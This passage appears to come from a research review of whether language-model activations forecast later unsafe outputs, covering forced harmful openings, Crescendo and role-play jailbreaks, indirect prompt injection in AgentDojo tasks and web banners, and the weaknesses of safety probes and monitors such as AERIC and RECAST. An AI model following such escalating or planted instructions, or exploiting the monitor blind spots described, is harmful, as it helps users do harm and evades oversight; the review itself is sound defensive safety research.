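| None | 65% / 90% | 83% / 92% | 77% / 92% | 68% / 91% |
| Random directions | 50% / 81% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 45% / 59% | 35% / 53% |
| J-Anchor | 1% / 0.3% | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% | 4% / 12% |

In three of the models, the refusal directions worked far better than random ones. In Gemma 4, random directions worked just as well, so the result there doesn't show that refusal was what the model lacked. The method also pushes the model towards refusal more strongly than restoring the signal lost to the opening would, because it sets its target at two or three times the larger of the two signals measured beforehand. A success therefore shows that a strong push towards refusal can stop a harmful answer, but not that the original loss of signal caused that answer.

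J-Anchor also changes how to interpret Kwon's early window. Yang and colleagues forced a 500-token opening, then intervened only on the text the model wrote itself. Harmful continuations still fell from 92% to 5% in Qwen3.5-4B and from 90% to 6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon's harm direction had done almost nothing at such positions. J-Anchor acts on many layers at once, uses refusal directions and keeps correcting as the text grows, and the studies also score their results differently. Kwon's result may therefore reflect the limits of one fairly weak intervention. A harmful opening makes a harmful continuation likely, but an intervention can still steer the model away from harm hundreds of tokens later.

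### The first token of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, so their first words are usually neither a refusal nor an agreement. In *First Token Matters* (September 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues compared three such models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They identified the attention components that contribute most to refusals in each chat model and used them to derive one refusal vector per layer. A token's score is its average projection onto these vectors across all layers.

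On harmful prompts, the scores of the two models in a pair stayed fairly close until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score remained high and the reasoning model's dropped. To compare the pairs, the researchers calculated

widening = (gap at the first generated token − gap at the last prompt token) / average size of the four scores

where the gap is the chat model's score minus the reasoning model's. Over 100 harmful prompts, the average widening was 189% for the Llama pair with 8 billion parameters, 100% for the Qwen pair with 14 billion and 20% for the Qwen pair with 7 billion.

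This drop is not a good measure of danger. It was much larger in the Llama pair than in the Qwen pair, but when the researchers tested the two reasoning models on the StrongReject collection of harmful requests, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 37% and the Qwen model to 49%. The smaller Qwen model's score stayed fairly stable on harmless prompts, but the Llama-based model's fell noticeably, so a fall at the start of reasoning can occur when there is nothing to refuse.

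One simple explanation is how the responses begin. Both reasoning models usually began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Such words dominated the vocabulary readout in the last layers whether the final answer was a refusal or harmful. The chat models typically began their refusals with words such as "I'm sorry", so the comparison at the first generated token is partly between two different words. Kwon's control with harmless openings showed how much the opening words can matter.

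The start of reasoning does influence safety, however. Yang and colleagues forced the two reasoning models to begin with one safety-related word, and the share of harmful answers fell from 49% to 20% in the Qwen model and from 37% to 4% in the Llama model. Adding the refusal vectors only at the first token brought the shares to 15% and 7%. They did not test a neutral opening word, so some of the gain may come from breaking the habit of starting with "Okay". Other researchers steer the first few reasoning steps or train models on unsafe reasoning to teach them to recover from it.

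A low refusal signal during reasoning may also be normal in models that refuse reliably at the end. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found a strong push towards refusal words at the start of the answer. It did not build up gradually during the reasoning, and it was about as strong when they switched reasoning off. Probes for harmfulness became less accurate in the middle of the reasoning and recovered at the start of the answer. Someone who monitors only the middle could mistake these weak readings for a loss of safety.

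### Forecasts from the first generated token

Unlike these studies, *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aimed to predict whether individual answers would be harmful. The researchers collected complete answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to prompts from five safety test sets, and three other models judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept only the answers on which all three judges agreed, then trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the activations that the answering model computes right after its first token.

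In every layer, the classifier first uses a linear probe with a penalty on its weights to select the numbers that help most to separate harmful from harmless answers. It then groups selected numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples, and averages each group. Finally, a small neural network classifies the answer using the averages from all layers. On one test set, this reduced 92,160 numbers per answer to 648, and the predictions became more accurate.

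Wang and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags. They appear to average this score with the F1 for harmless answers. ForeSight scored 64 to 79 out of 100 on Llama and 72 to 83 on Qwen, and beat the other methods in nine of the ten combinations of model and test set. In the tenth, a simpler detector that also used first-token activations scored 70 to ForeSight's 64.

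These scores are much more informative on some test sets than on others. On HarmEval, one of the five, ForeSight classified 79% of Llama's answers correctly, but labeling every answer harmless would have been correct about 60% of the time. ForeSight's highest F1 on HarmEval, 83 for Qwen, is based on very few harmful answers. The reported figures imply that only about one answer in 94 was harmful, and that ForeSight caught every harmful answer but also wrongly flagged one harmless answer for each one it caught.

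The comparisons with text classifiers don't show how much the activations add to the visible text. Several safety filters and general models read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, and mostly did worse than ForeSight. But the researchers did not train them for this task, and a filter may reasonably label an opening harmless when nothing harmful has appeared yet. The only text classifier they trained on the same labels as ForeSight read the first ten tokens of the answer but not the prompt. A stronger comparison would use a text classifier trained on those labels that reads both.

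The forecasts also transferred poorly between test sets, especially for Llama. When ForeSight was trained on one set, its average F1 on the other four was 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen. These scores were higher than those of the other trained detectors, but some were close to what a classifier gets by always choosing the more common label.

Within one test set, a classifier trained to predict risk from the response's first token remained useful at later tokens, though its performance declined for Qwen while staying steady for Llama. It was less accurate just before the first token, so the model's first word, or the processing of it, adds information that the prompt alone doesn't provide. In a small editing test, moving the first-token activations away from the predicted risk lowered the share of harmful answers from 79% to 70%. A random change lowered it to 74%, so about half of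 the effect may be unrelated to risk.

ForeSight comes fairly close to testing disposition, because it compares answers that have barely begun and that end differently. But it mostly predicts whether a model will comply with a request in the first place. It doesn't show that an answer that opens with a refusal will turn harmful later, or that the model's next turn will be harmful.

### Attention to the harmful request

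A harmful request can influence later tokens only through attention, so the amount of attention it receives might seem a natural measure of recovery. Attention runs in several parallel units per layer, called heads. At each new token, a head calculates a relevance score s for every token so far and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (sum of e^(sₖ) over all tokens k)

The head then adds up information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Since the weights sum to 1, a request's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a 20-token request would get 20% of the weight in a context of 100 tokens and 5% in a context of 400, without any change in the model's judgement of the request.

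Attention to the request also helps to produce refusals, because the later layers can act on a request's harmfulness only if attention has delivered that information. Weng and colleagues examined 18 base models and their chat versions. In all 36 models, probes detected harmfulness more accurately from what attention adds to the stream than from what the MLPs add, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs contributed more than attention to the push towards refusal words on harmful prompts. Chat training strengthened the MLPs' push in every pair and concentrated it in the last quarter of the network, but it did not generally make harmfulness easier to detect.

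Less attention to harmful text can mean a weaker refusal. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that as Qwen3-14B's reasoning grew longer, attention to the harmful request fell relative to the rest of the prompt, and the refusal signal weakened. A monitor that treated falling attention as a return to safety would have reported an improvement as the model's refusal signal weakened.

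Attention to the model's own opening can have the opposite effect, making refusal less likely. Kwon stopped the early tokens of the answer from attending to the forced phrase, and rescaled the remaining attention weights so they still summed to 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt changed neither figure much. Blocking attention to the phrase only later in the answer had almost no effect.

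Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to test whether the forced phrase had been suppressing a safety mechanism that came back once the model could no longer attend to the phrase. Blocking attention to the phrase reduced harmful content there too, from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%. The forced phrase seems to work mainly because models continue the text they are given. Safety training affects what the model writes when the phrase is blocked. When blocking took probability away from the harmful continuation, the chat model gave about eight times as much of that probability to refusal words as the base model did.

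A moderate fall in attention to a harmful request might change nothing. Halving the attention weights on the forced phrase left refusal at 3%, and only removing them completely had an effect. Information about the request can also reach a later token indirectly, if that token attends to a sentence of the refusal that names the request. Direct attention to the request could then fall to nearly zero while the harm signal stays high.

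These measurements all come from prompts, reasoning or answers in progress, and none tracks attention after a completed refusal. Kwon's method would suit that case. A researcher could block attention from a later turn to the refused request and compare the result with blocking an equal amount of attention to other text. If the model answered a harmful follow-up more readily when its attention to the refused request was blocked, that attention had been helping it to refuse.

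## Multi-turn chats: does a safe turn predict a safe conversation?

A refusal rarely ends a conversation. The user can rephrase the request, ask for a smaller part of it or change the subject, and the model answers with the earlier turns still in its context. If an unsafe signal that remains after a refusal matters in ordinary use, it should help predict which of these conversations later produce an unsafe answer.

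### Safe answers that don't last

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested how long safe answers last in conversations about medicines, using 500 invented, physician-reviewed scenarios. In each one, a user describes a serious illness, says they will treat it themselves and asks what to take. In two follow-up messages, the user pursues the same aim in another way, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe. All three messages are fixed in advance, so the user never adapts to the model's answers.

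Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went through every scenario, with their reasoning modes off where possible. GPT-4o labelled all the answers. An unsafe answer helps the user carry out the plan, for instance by recommending a drug or a dose. A "leaky" answer gives relevant information about medicines without helping the user carry out the plan.

The first answer was safe in 2,915 of the 4,000 conversations, but 1,789 of these (61.4%) later contained an unsafe answer. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 96.2%. Of the 2,521 unsafe second answers, 495 (19.6%) were followed by a safe third answer. Two physicians labelled a sample of 400 conversations. By their labels, 60.1% of the conversations that started safely later became unsafe, compared with 54.7% by GPT-4o's labels, so the automated labels probably understate this rate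 slightly.

A safe first answer partly predicts a safe second one. The second answer was unsafe in 53.7% of conversations that opened safely and in 88.8% of those that opened unsafely, though part of this difference must come from the models and scenarios. The user's next message mattered at least as much. Among conversations that opened safely, the second answer was unsafe 21.5% of the time when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy, and 79.9% of the time when the user drew a comparison with other people. Someone who sees only the first answer doesn't know which of these messages will come next.

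The data also allow a rough check of whether a model is more likely to give an unsafe answer if it gave one earlier in the conversation. In 81 conversations, the model gave an unsafe answer and then a safe one, and its third answer was unsafe in 12 of them (14.8%). After two safe answers, the third was unsafe in 131 of 1,092 conversations (12.0%). But the two groups contain different mixes of models. If each model had failed as often as it did after two safe answers, the third answer would have been unsafe in about 8 of the 81 conversations. The difference between 8 and 12 is too small to show that a model is more likely to fail after it has failed and recovered.

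Jamil and Schmitt collected no activations, so their results don't show what happened inside the models. The harm signal may have stayed high while the model complied, as Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks. Or it may have fallen because the follow-up sounded milder, as it did when Karne softened the wording of requests. The 61.4% is therefore not the rate at which a hidden unsafe state shows up in a model's answers. Jamil and Schmitt think the pattern fits models that give too little weight to an intention stated earlier, but they say their test doesn't identify the mechanism.

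### Resetting a conversation without deleting it

If earlier turns in a conversation have skewed a model's answers, the user can ask it to start afresh. *Reset Is Not Recovery* measured how well this works on factual multiple-choice questions. The user suggests a wrong answer, then claims to be pretty sure of it, then insists that it is definitely correct, and the model replies each time. The user then withdraws the pressure, tentatively at first, and finally tells the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference completely and answer only from factual knowledge.

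The study compared the probability of the wrong answer w after this reset with its probability when the same question opens a conversation:

gap = P(w after pressure and reset) − P(w in a clean conversation)

Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from the harder MMLU-Pro. The wrong answer's average probability was 0.101 in the clean conversation and 0.404 after the reset, a gap of 0.303. The gap varied widely. It was 0.734 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on MMLU-Pro, while Llama-3.1-8B ended slightly below its clean baseline on TruthfulQA.

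The formula for the size of a leftover signal also applies to these probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the pressure raised the wrong answer's probability in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.166 to 0.897, and the reset lowered it to 0.665, so 68% of the rise remained. In Qwen2.5-7B, only about 1% of the rise remained on the same questions, but 29% remained on MMLU-Pro.

The study then took five combinations of model and question set that had large gaps and removed pressure turns from the conversation, starting with the most insistent. The final reset instruction stayed the same.

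| Pressure turns still in the conversation | Average gap after the reset |
|---|---|
| Weak, medium and strong | 0.462 |
| Weak and medium | 0.408 |
| Weak only | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

A single mild suggestion produced 60% of the full gap, even though the user later withdrew it. The gap disappeared only when no pressure turns remained.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the text from that of an altered internal state. Deleting the pressure turns means recomputing all later activations, which would also have removed any altered state.

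The study measured only answer probabilities, so how the influence reaches the final answer remains open. The model may attend directly to the old pressure turns when it answers, or the tokens in between may already carry a conclusion drawn from them. One could test this by blocking attention to the pressure turns while keeping the saved states of the later tokens. If the gap persisted, the later states would be carrying it. The study also kept the model's own replies in the history, and a model that has already agreed to a wrong answer may repeat it to stay consistent.

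Results for other repairs confirm that new instructions rarely work while the old text remains. In the study, a repair counted as successful if it brought five measures, including accuracy and the gap, close to their clean values. The reset instruction, an explicit admission by the user that they were wrong, and a warning in the system prompt each succeeded in 2 of 14 combinations. Asking the model to verify its answer first succeeded in 3. Replacing the history with a neutral summary succeeded in 11, and rebuilding the task without the user's claims succeeded in 12. Deleting the history was certain to succeed in all 14, because the remaining prompt is identical to the clean one.

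Merely mentioning the wrong answer had a smaller effect than pressure. The gap was 0.303 under pressure, 0.165 when the earlier turn said that some people mention this answer, and 0.072 when it called the answer incorrect. The study presents this as evidence that exposure alone doesn't explain the result. But the controls mention the answer only once, while the pressure conversations repeat it in three user turns and may contain replies in which the model agrees. Repetition may therefore explain some of the difference between 0.165 and 0.303.

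The earlier text doesn't make failure inevitable. When the study kept the entire history but added trusted evidence built from the answer key, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. That evidence more or less supplies the answer, so the result shows only that later text can outweigh earlier text.

Deleting the history creates a safety problem that doesn't arise with factual questions. In the conversations about medicines, the first message contains the user's plan to treat a serious illness alone. Without that message, a follow-up about the usual dose looks like an ordinary question. Deletion would also remove the model's refusal, and a refusal in the context can make later refusals more likely.

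### Harmful answers with a weak harm signal

Most studies of internal states in longer conversations examine deliberate attacks. In the Crescendo attack, the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden subject in small steps, often by building on the model's own replies. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines five successful Crescendo conversations, using Llama-3-8B and a version of it trained to break off when its activations resemble those of harmful text.

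The researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read. Any difference in the model's activations on the answer therefore had to come from the context. A probe trained on single question-and-answer pairs classified each token of the answer as harmful or harmless.

In four of the five conversations, the probe labelled far fewer tokens harmful when the context included the last two exchanges than when it included only the last one. The share tended to fall further as the researchers added earlier turns, and with the whole conversation included, the answer resembled harmless text more than harmful text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the harmful share rose considerably.

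The escalating conversation therefore seems to keep the model from representing the harm, or at least to keep this probe from detecting it. The probe was right on 99.7% of test tokens for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one, but all of those tokens came from single exchanges. The researchers also seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from one answer could appear in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that the probe may respond to some other difference between its training examples and the long conversations. A score near zero could then mean that the direction no longer works in long conversations.

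The hardened model gives some independent support for their reading, because its defence relies on its internal states and not on the researchers' probe. In automated trials, Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model and 64.2% against the original. Earlier work had found an average success rate of only 3.8% for single-prompt attacks. The internal pattern that normally triggers the defence was apparently missing or too weak in many of the Crescendo conversations.

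Two variations help locate the cause. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave almost the same readings, so it mattered little whether the model appeared to have written the earlier replies itself. Preventing the final answer from drawing on those replies raised the harmful share in some conversations but barely changed it in others, where the wording of the user's questions probably mattered more.

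In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure with a different internal measurement. For a given message, their detector calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely. It then computes the cosine similarity between these changes and the average changes for known harmful requests. They applied the detector to groups of consecutive user messages and used the highest score in each conversation.

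With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector separated 537 attacks written by people from artificial harmless chats with an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 real chats of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and a threshold chosen on the artificial chats flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, scoring each message separately did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and scoring longer stretches ranked the attacks below ordinary chats. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector performed close to chance even on the attacks written by people.

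This detector's input excludes the model's replies, so it doesn't measure the model's state during the conversation. Its failure on Crescendo may be partly because user messages in such attacks look harmless without the replies. Even so, both studies suggest that gradual escalation is hard to monitor. A leftover harm signal can warn of a later failure only if the harm produces a signal in the first place, and in a gradual escalation it may never produce a clear one.

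### Paths between refusal and compliance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, led Llama-3-8B through role-play conversations designed to make it comply, and projected its activations onto the refusal direction at each turn. In the final layer, the score was 2.35 for the original direct request, 0.13 after the first turn of the role-play, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

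Most of the fall in the refusal score (94%) happened by the end of the first turn, when Li and colleagues had also replaced the direct request with a softer one and given it a fictional setting. The change of wording could account for most of the drop, though they describe it as a steady drift away from refusal caused by the model's earlier compliant replies. The later decline is real but small, and testing whether it has anything to do with safety would require comparing it with a harmless role-play of the same length. Li and colleagues advise against a monitor that relies on this score alone, because harmless technical discussions and creative writing also score low.

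They also drew the model's path through two regions of a plot, one for refusal and one for compliance. In the role-play conversations, the path jumps from the first region to the second and then moves in short steps. With two other kinds of attack, it stays nearer the border. The plot uses t-SNE, a method that arranges activations with thousands of numbers as points on a flat page. It moves the points around until it has made this sum as small as possible:

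cost = sum over all pairs of points of p × log(p / q)

Here p expresses how close two activations are in the original space, and q how close their points are in the plot. Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the loss, while misjudging the distance between two remote activations adds little. The plot therefore shows fairly reliably which activations are neighbours, but the distance between two groups and the length of a path may not match the original space. The plot alone can't establish that one attack moves the model further than another.

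A different kind of plot can hide a separation that exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues made theirs with principal component analysis, keeping the two directions along which the data vary most. For the original Llama model, these directions captured only 6.7% of the variation, and harmful and harmless answers overlapped heavily in the plot. The probe used all 4,096 numbers and separated the same answers almost perfectly.

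Even an accurate picture of these paths would be of little use for predicting a failure. The final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so when the model is about to accept a request, activations there should resemble those of other accepted requests. The paths could forecast a failure only if they already differed at an early turn that was still safe, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

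Their experiments on the conversation text are more informative about what leads to failure. They kept the final question the same and changed what came before it. Shuffling or shortening the history made the model comply less often, and so did inserting a refusal, especially late in the conversation. The effect of the inserted refusal agrees with the carryover that Simhi and colleagues measured, in which models were more likely to refuse if they had just refused. Because of this carryover, the role-play method replaced refusals in the history with harmless replies, so its falling scores don't show what happens when a refusal stays in the context.

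### Forecasts from activations and from text

*AERIC* (2026) uses activations to warn of harm before it appears in an answer. At each token, it calculates three scores from the activations that the model has already produced:

risk = hazard − α × support + β × drift

The hazard score estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The support score is high for cautious or calming replies, which can contain the same emotional language as harmful ones. The drift score compares the current activation with one from the prompt and is high when the difference resembles the difference seen in earlier unsafe answers. The constants α and β weight the last two scores. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, the monitor averages the risk over time. Each new average is 30% current risk and 70% previous average.

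The researchers compared AERIC with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it appears. AERIC, reading the activations of Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which the harm depends on context, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. The text guard scored 0.683 and 0.822. These results only suggest a small advantage for activations, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both sets and the guard had not been trained on the same examples as AERIC.

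The comparison uses AERIC's score at the end of the answer, so these results also aren't forecasts. The hazard score, the part trained to forecast, reached 0.684 by itself on DiaSafety, about the same as the text guard, and 0.687 on harmful advice, much worse than the guard. Most of AERIC's success on advice came from adding the support score.

A separate test measured how early the monitor reacts. With Qwen3-8B, it raised an alarm within eight tokens for 58% of the requests in HarmBench and within 64 tokens for 64%, compared with 11% within 64 tokens for the text guard. But every request in this test is harmful, and an alarm counts even if the model goes on to refuse, so an early alarm may show only that the monitor has detected a harmful prompt. The comparison also favours AERIC because its threshold was set on separate data to allow up to 10% false alarms, while the guard used its default.

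AERIC looks ahead within one answer, but a chat monitor should ideally look ahead to later turns. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, a system that does this from the text alone. After every exchange, RECAST estimates the probability that the first violation will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the risk of a violation within three turns is 0.6, so RECAST would give a warning at a threshold of 0.5.

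RECAST flagged 88.3% of violations an average of 2.41 turns before they occurred, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of cases. It caught 79.4% of violations in conversations of up to three turns and 93.2% after eight or more turns, but false alarms rose from 5.3% to 19.3%. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes another monitor without access to activations, which tracks changes of subject, the information already disclosed and the weakening of refusals.

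The 88.3% depends on Lin and colleagues' collection of 10,000 conversations, half of which were harmful and came from known kinds of attack. If one real conversation in a thousand led to a violation and the false alarm rate stayed the same, RECAST would give more than 120 false warnings for each correct one. It was also less effective as a defence. Its warnings reduced the average success rate of four attack methods from 71.5% to 45.9%. Two of the four methods were absent from its training data.

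RECAST's 88.3% and AERIC's AUROC of 0.714 can't be ranked because RECAST's figure is the share of violations caught at a chosen threshold, several turns ahead, while AERIC's measures how well a score sorts finished answers. A fair test would give both kinds of monitor the same conversations, all safe so far, and have them predict which will fail at a later turn. The conversations in TAF-MED would suit this, since one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, has public weights. It opened safely in 219 conversations and later failed in 174 of them. The text monitor should see the first exchange, and either both monitors or neither should see the next question.

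Without such a comparison, there is no good evidence that internal readings predict later turns better than the visible conversation does. Their clearest advantage so far is speed during an answer. AERIC increased generation time by 2.3%, while the text guard that checked every token increased it by 79%. But a text monitor that runs only once per turn can add just as little time, and RECAST increased response time by about 1.4%.

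## Agents: forecasting an unsafe action while behaviour is still safe

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account, a file system or a command line. In a chat, an unsafe answer does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can itself delete a file or send out a password. A useful warning therefore has to come before the action. It also has to distinguish agents about to act unsafely from those that have only read something dangerous.

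### The moment before a tool call

An agent works in a loop. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, write step t as

aₜ ~ agent(cₜ₋₁), then oₜ ~ environment(cₜ₋₁, aₜ), then cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

where c is the context, a the action and o the observation that comes back. At first, the context holds only the developer's instructions and the user's task. The model reads the context, may write out some reasoning, and then chooses an action, usually a tool call. Software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads everything again.

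An attacker can exploit this loop by planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or web page. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Many researchers study it with AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that gives agents ordinary tasks and hides such instructions in the results of tool calls.

Once the model has written a tool call, software can inspect it before running it. Sinha included a simple rule that compared the tool's name with a list of unsafe tools. The rule separated unsafe runs from all others perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed because the same list defined which runs were unsafe. An internal warning improves on inspecting the call only if it comes before the model has written the call, or if the written call looks harmless.

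### One alarm for every attacked agent

Sinha tested Qwen2.5-7B on 40 AgentDojo tasks, both without an attack and with each of six planted instructions, which gave 240 attacked cases. In one attacked case, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and a calendar entry tells the agent to send an email first. A case counted as unsafe if the model's first tool call used a tool that served the planted instruction, which happened in 141 of the 240 attacked cases.

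Each run had three steps and the action was at the third, so a warning could come at most two steps early. Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, with unsafe cases in one class and everything else in the other.

| Group | Cases | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, unsafe action | 141 | 141 |
| Attacked, safe action | 99 | 99 |
| Clean | 40 | 18 |

The probe flagged every agent that acted unsafely (first row), but it also flagged every attacked agent that behaved safely. Among attacked agents, 59% acted unsafely, and the alarm did not help predict which ones.

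The probe does only slightly better when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It separated attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones perfectly (1.000). Its AUROC for separating unsafe cases from attacked-but-safe ones was 0.629 using all three steps and 0.672 using only the two before the action.

An agent that has read a planted instruction but continued with the user's task belongs in the second row. Its activations still differ from those of a clean run, so an alarm based on that difference would go off even though its output was safe. The alarm would correctly detect an attack, but it would show only that the agent had read the instruction, not that it was disposed to obey it.

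### Training on attacked cases only

The probe's failure came largely from its training classes. It compared an activation's distance to the average of each class, so its direction is roughly the difference between the two averages. With 99 attacked-but-safe cases and 40 clean ones in the second class, this difference is

v = (99/139) × [mean(unsafe) − mean(attacked, safe)] + (40/139) × [mean(unsafe) − mean(clean)]

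The first bracket reflects whether the agent obeys, and the second also includes the effect of reading the attack. The second has a weight of only 29%, but it can dominate if reading an attack changes the activations much more than obeying it does.

Probes trained the same way on two other models learned different things. In Mistral-7B, the probe predicted unsafe actions fairly well before they happened, with an AUROC of 0.835, but it tended to score clean cases above attacked cases where the model stayed safe. In OLMo-2-7B, the probe detected both the attack and the coming action. Clean cases made up 11% and 13% of the second class in these models, so their share alone can't explain the difference.

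Sinha then removed the clean cases and trained new probes to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the 99 attacked-but-safe ones, using only the steps before the action. The same kind of probe now reached 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853, so the activations did contain a signal about the coming action.

The signal was also present in the text. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the visible prompt, giving more weight to distinctive ones, reached 0.855. When Sinha kept all cases with the same user task together in either the training or the test set, the logistic probe averaged 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780, a difference well within the uncertainty. A simpler text classifier scored only 0.673 on that stricter test, so using it as the only baseline would have greatly overstated the value of the activations.

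This parity is less surprising in light of a formal point in Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If Y is the outcome, O everything in the model's context and A an activation, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that A adds no information about Y to someone who already has O. The model computes A from O, so nothing can be in A that isn't at least implicit in O. A probe can still have a practical advantage if it needs fewer examples or less computation than a text classifier to extract the same information.

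Sinha's results are mixed on whether probes outperform the text classifier on unfamiliar attacks. On travel tasks, the simpler probe scored 0.837 and the text classifier 0.717, though only 15 cases were unsafe. On four other phrasings of the attack, the text classifier scored 0.794 and the simpler probe 0.756. The logistic probe, which had done best on familiar cases, scored only 0.684 on the travel tasks and 0.572 on the other phrasings.

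Sinha also asked Qwen itself to estimate whether the context contained an attack and whether it would comply. Qwen detected attacks almost perfectly, but its forecasts of whether it would comply had an AUROC of only 0.615. Even when a model can report that it recognises an attack, this is weak evidence of what it will do next.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, offer a possible account of how an agent that obeys a planted command differs internally from one that resists. They calculated a direction from pairs in which the same command was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise. They then applied it unchanged to 96 AgentDojo runs in which the attack had succeeded and 96 in which the agent had resisted. The direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.835, though it was near chance in early layers. This is consistent with hijacked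 agents representing the planted text more like a genuine instruction, but it does not show whether changing that representation would change the action.

### Probes that respond to the situation

Earlier in 2026, Fomin, David and LeVi concluded that probes of a model's internal state detect the situation and not the action. Their negative result may have a similar cause to the failure of Sinha's first probe. By Sinha's account, they found a direction that perfectly separated two constructed classes, but it did not fire in any of 143 contexts checked before the model's turn, or in any of 342 prefilled cases, although the model went on to act unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801.

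Sinha suggests that the choice of training classes could produce this pattern, but did not rerun the other study's data. Sinha's first probe fired on every attacked case and the other study's direction fired on none, but in both studies, success at separating constructed classes did not carry over to predicting actions. The score of 0.801 is not far below what Sinha's retrained probes achieved, so the two sets of results conflict less than their main conclusions suggest.

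A probe meant to detect attacks may detect something more superficial. The one in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* seems to have detected overlaid text. To test this, the paper replaced the malicious instruction in the banner but kept the banner's position, font and colour.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
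| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary interface instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish. It tended to score malicious instructions higher than ordinary ones, so it may have detected some meaning or style, but this comparison used only five ordinary instructions and 20 test runs.

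Tests that hid attacks in a page's code or in tool results had another flaw, because the attacks made the prompt longer. A classifier that used four numbers, including the change in prompt length, identified these attacks perfectly, while the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. The classifier would not work as a real monitor, because measuring that change requires a clean copy of the same step.

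The paper proposes that reports of such a probe also include a baseline of this kind, direct comparisons with matched harmless banners, and confidence intervals calculated by resampling whole runs. If the probe does no better than the gibberish baseline, the result supports only the claim that it distinguishes clean pages from this particular attack. The model was replaying recorded correct actions, so the labels show only whether an attack was present, and even a probe that passed these checks would not be forecasting behaviour.

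A probe used to forecast unsafe actions can also pick up signs that the agent is about to call any tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether a task needs a tool call. Sinha cites an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 for such predictions with no attacker involved. If unsafe runs end in a tool call more often than safe ones, a probe could predict them without detecting danger. A fair test would compare safe and unsafe runs in which the agent is about to call the same tool.

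### A look-ahead test with no safe cases

*Agent MechSuits* reports up to 96.77% accuracy in predicting a harmful command one step ahead. Luo and colleagues gave 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks to agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They trained a probe to read the activations just before each step, then applied it to the step before a harmful one.

The look-ahead test contains 31 steps for Qwen2.5-7B and 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, each followed by a harmful step. Because the set has no safe cases, "accuracy" is the share of harmful steps that the probe predicted, 30 of 31 for Qwen and 12 of 13 for Llama. A monitor that raised an alarm at every step would have scored 100%. An appendix to the paper does call the measure recall, and reports averages of 89.7% for Qwen and 96.9% for Llama over five training runs.

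All these steps also come from malicious tasks, so the harmful request was already in the context. A probe that only detected the request would pass the test without predicting the agent's later actions. The test lacks a comparison set of similar early steps from malicious tasks in which the agent never went on to issue a harmful command. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the look-ahead data are sparse and unbalanced, and present the result as preliminary. The agents they tested often attempted the whole task in one command, which left few harmless first steps to study.

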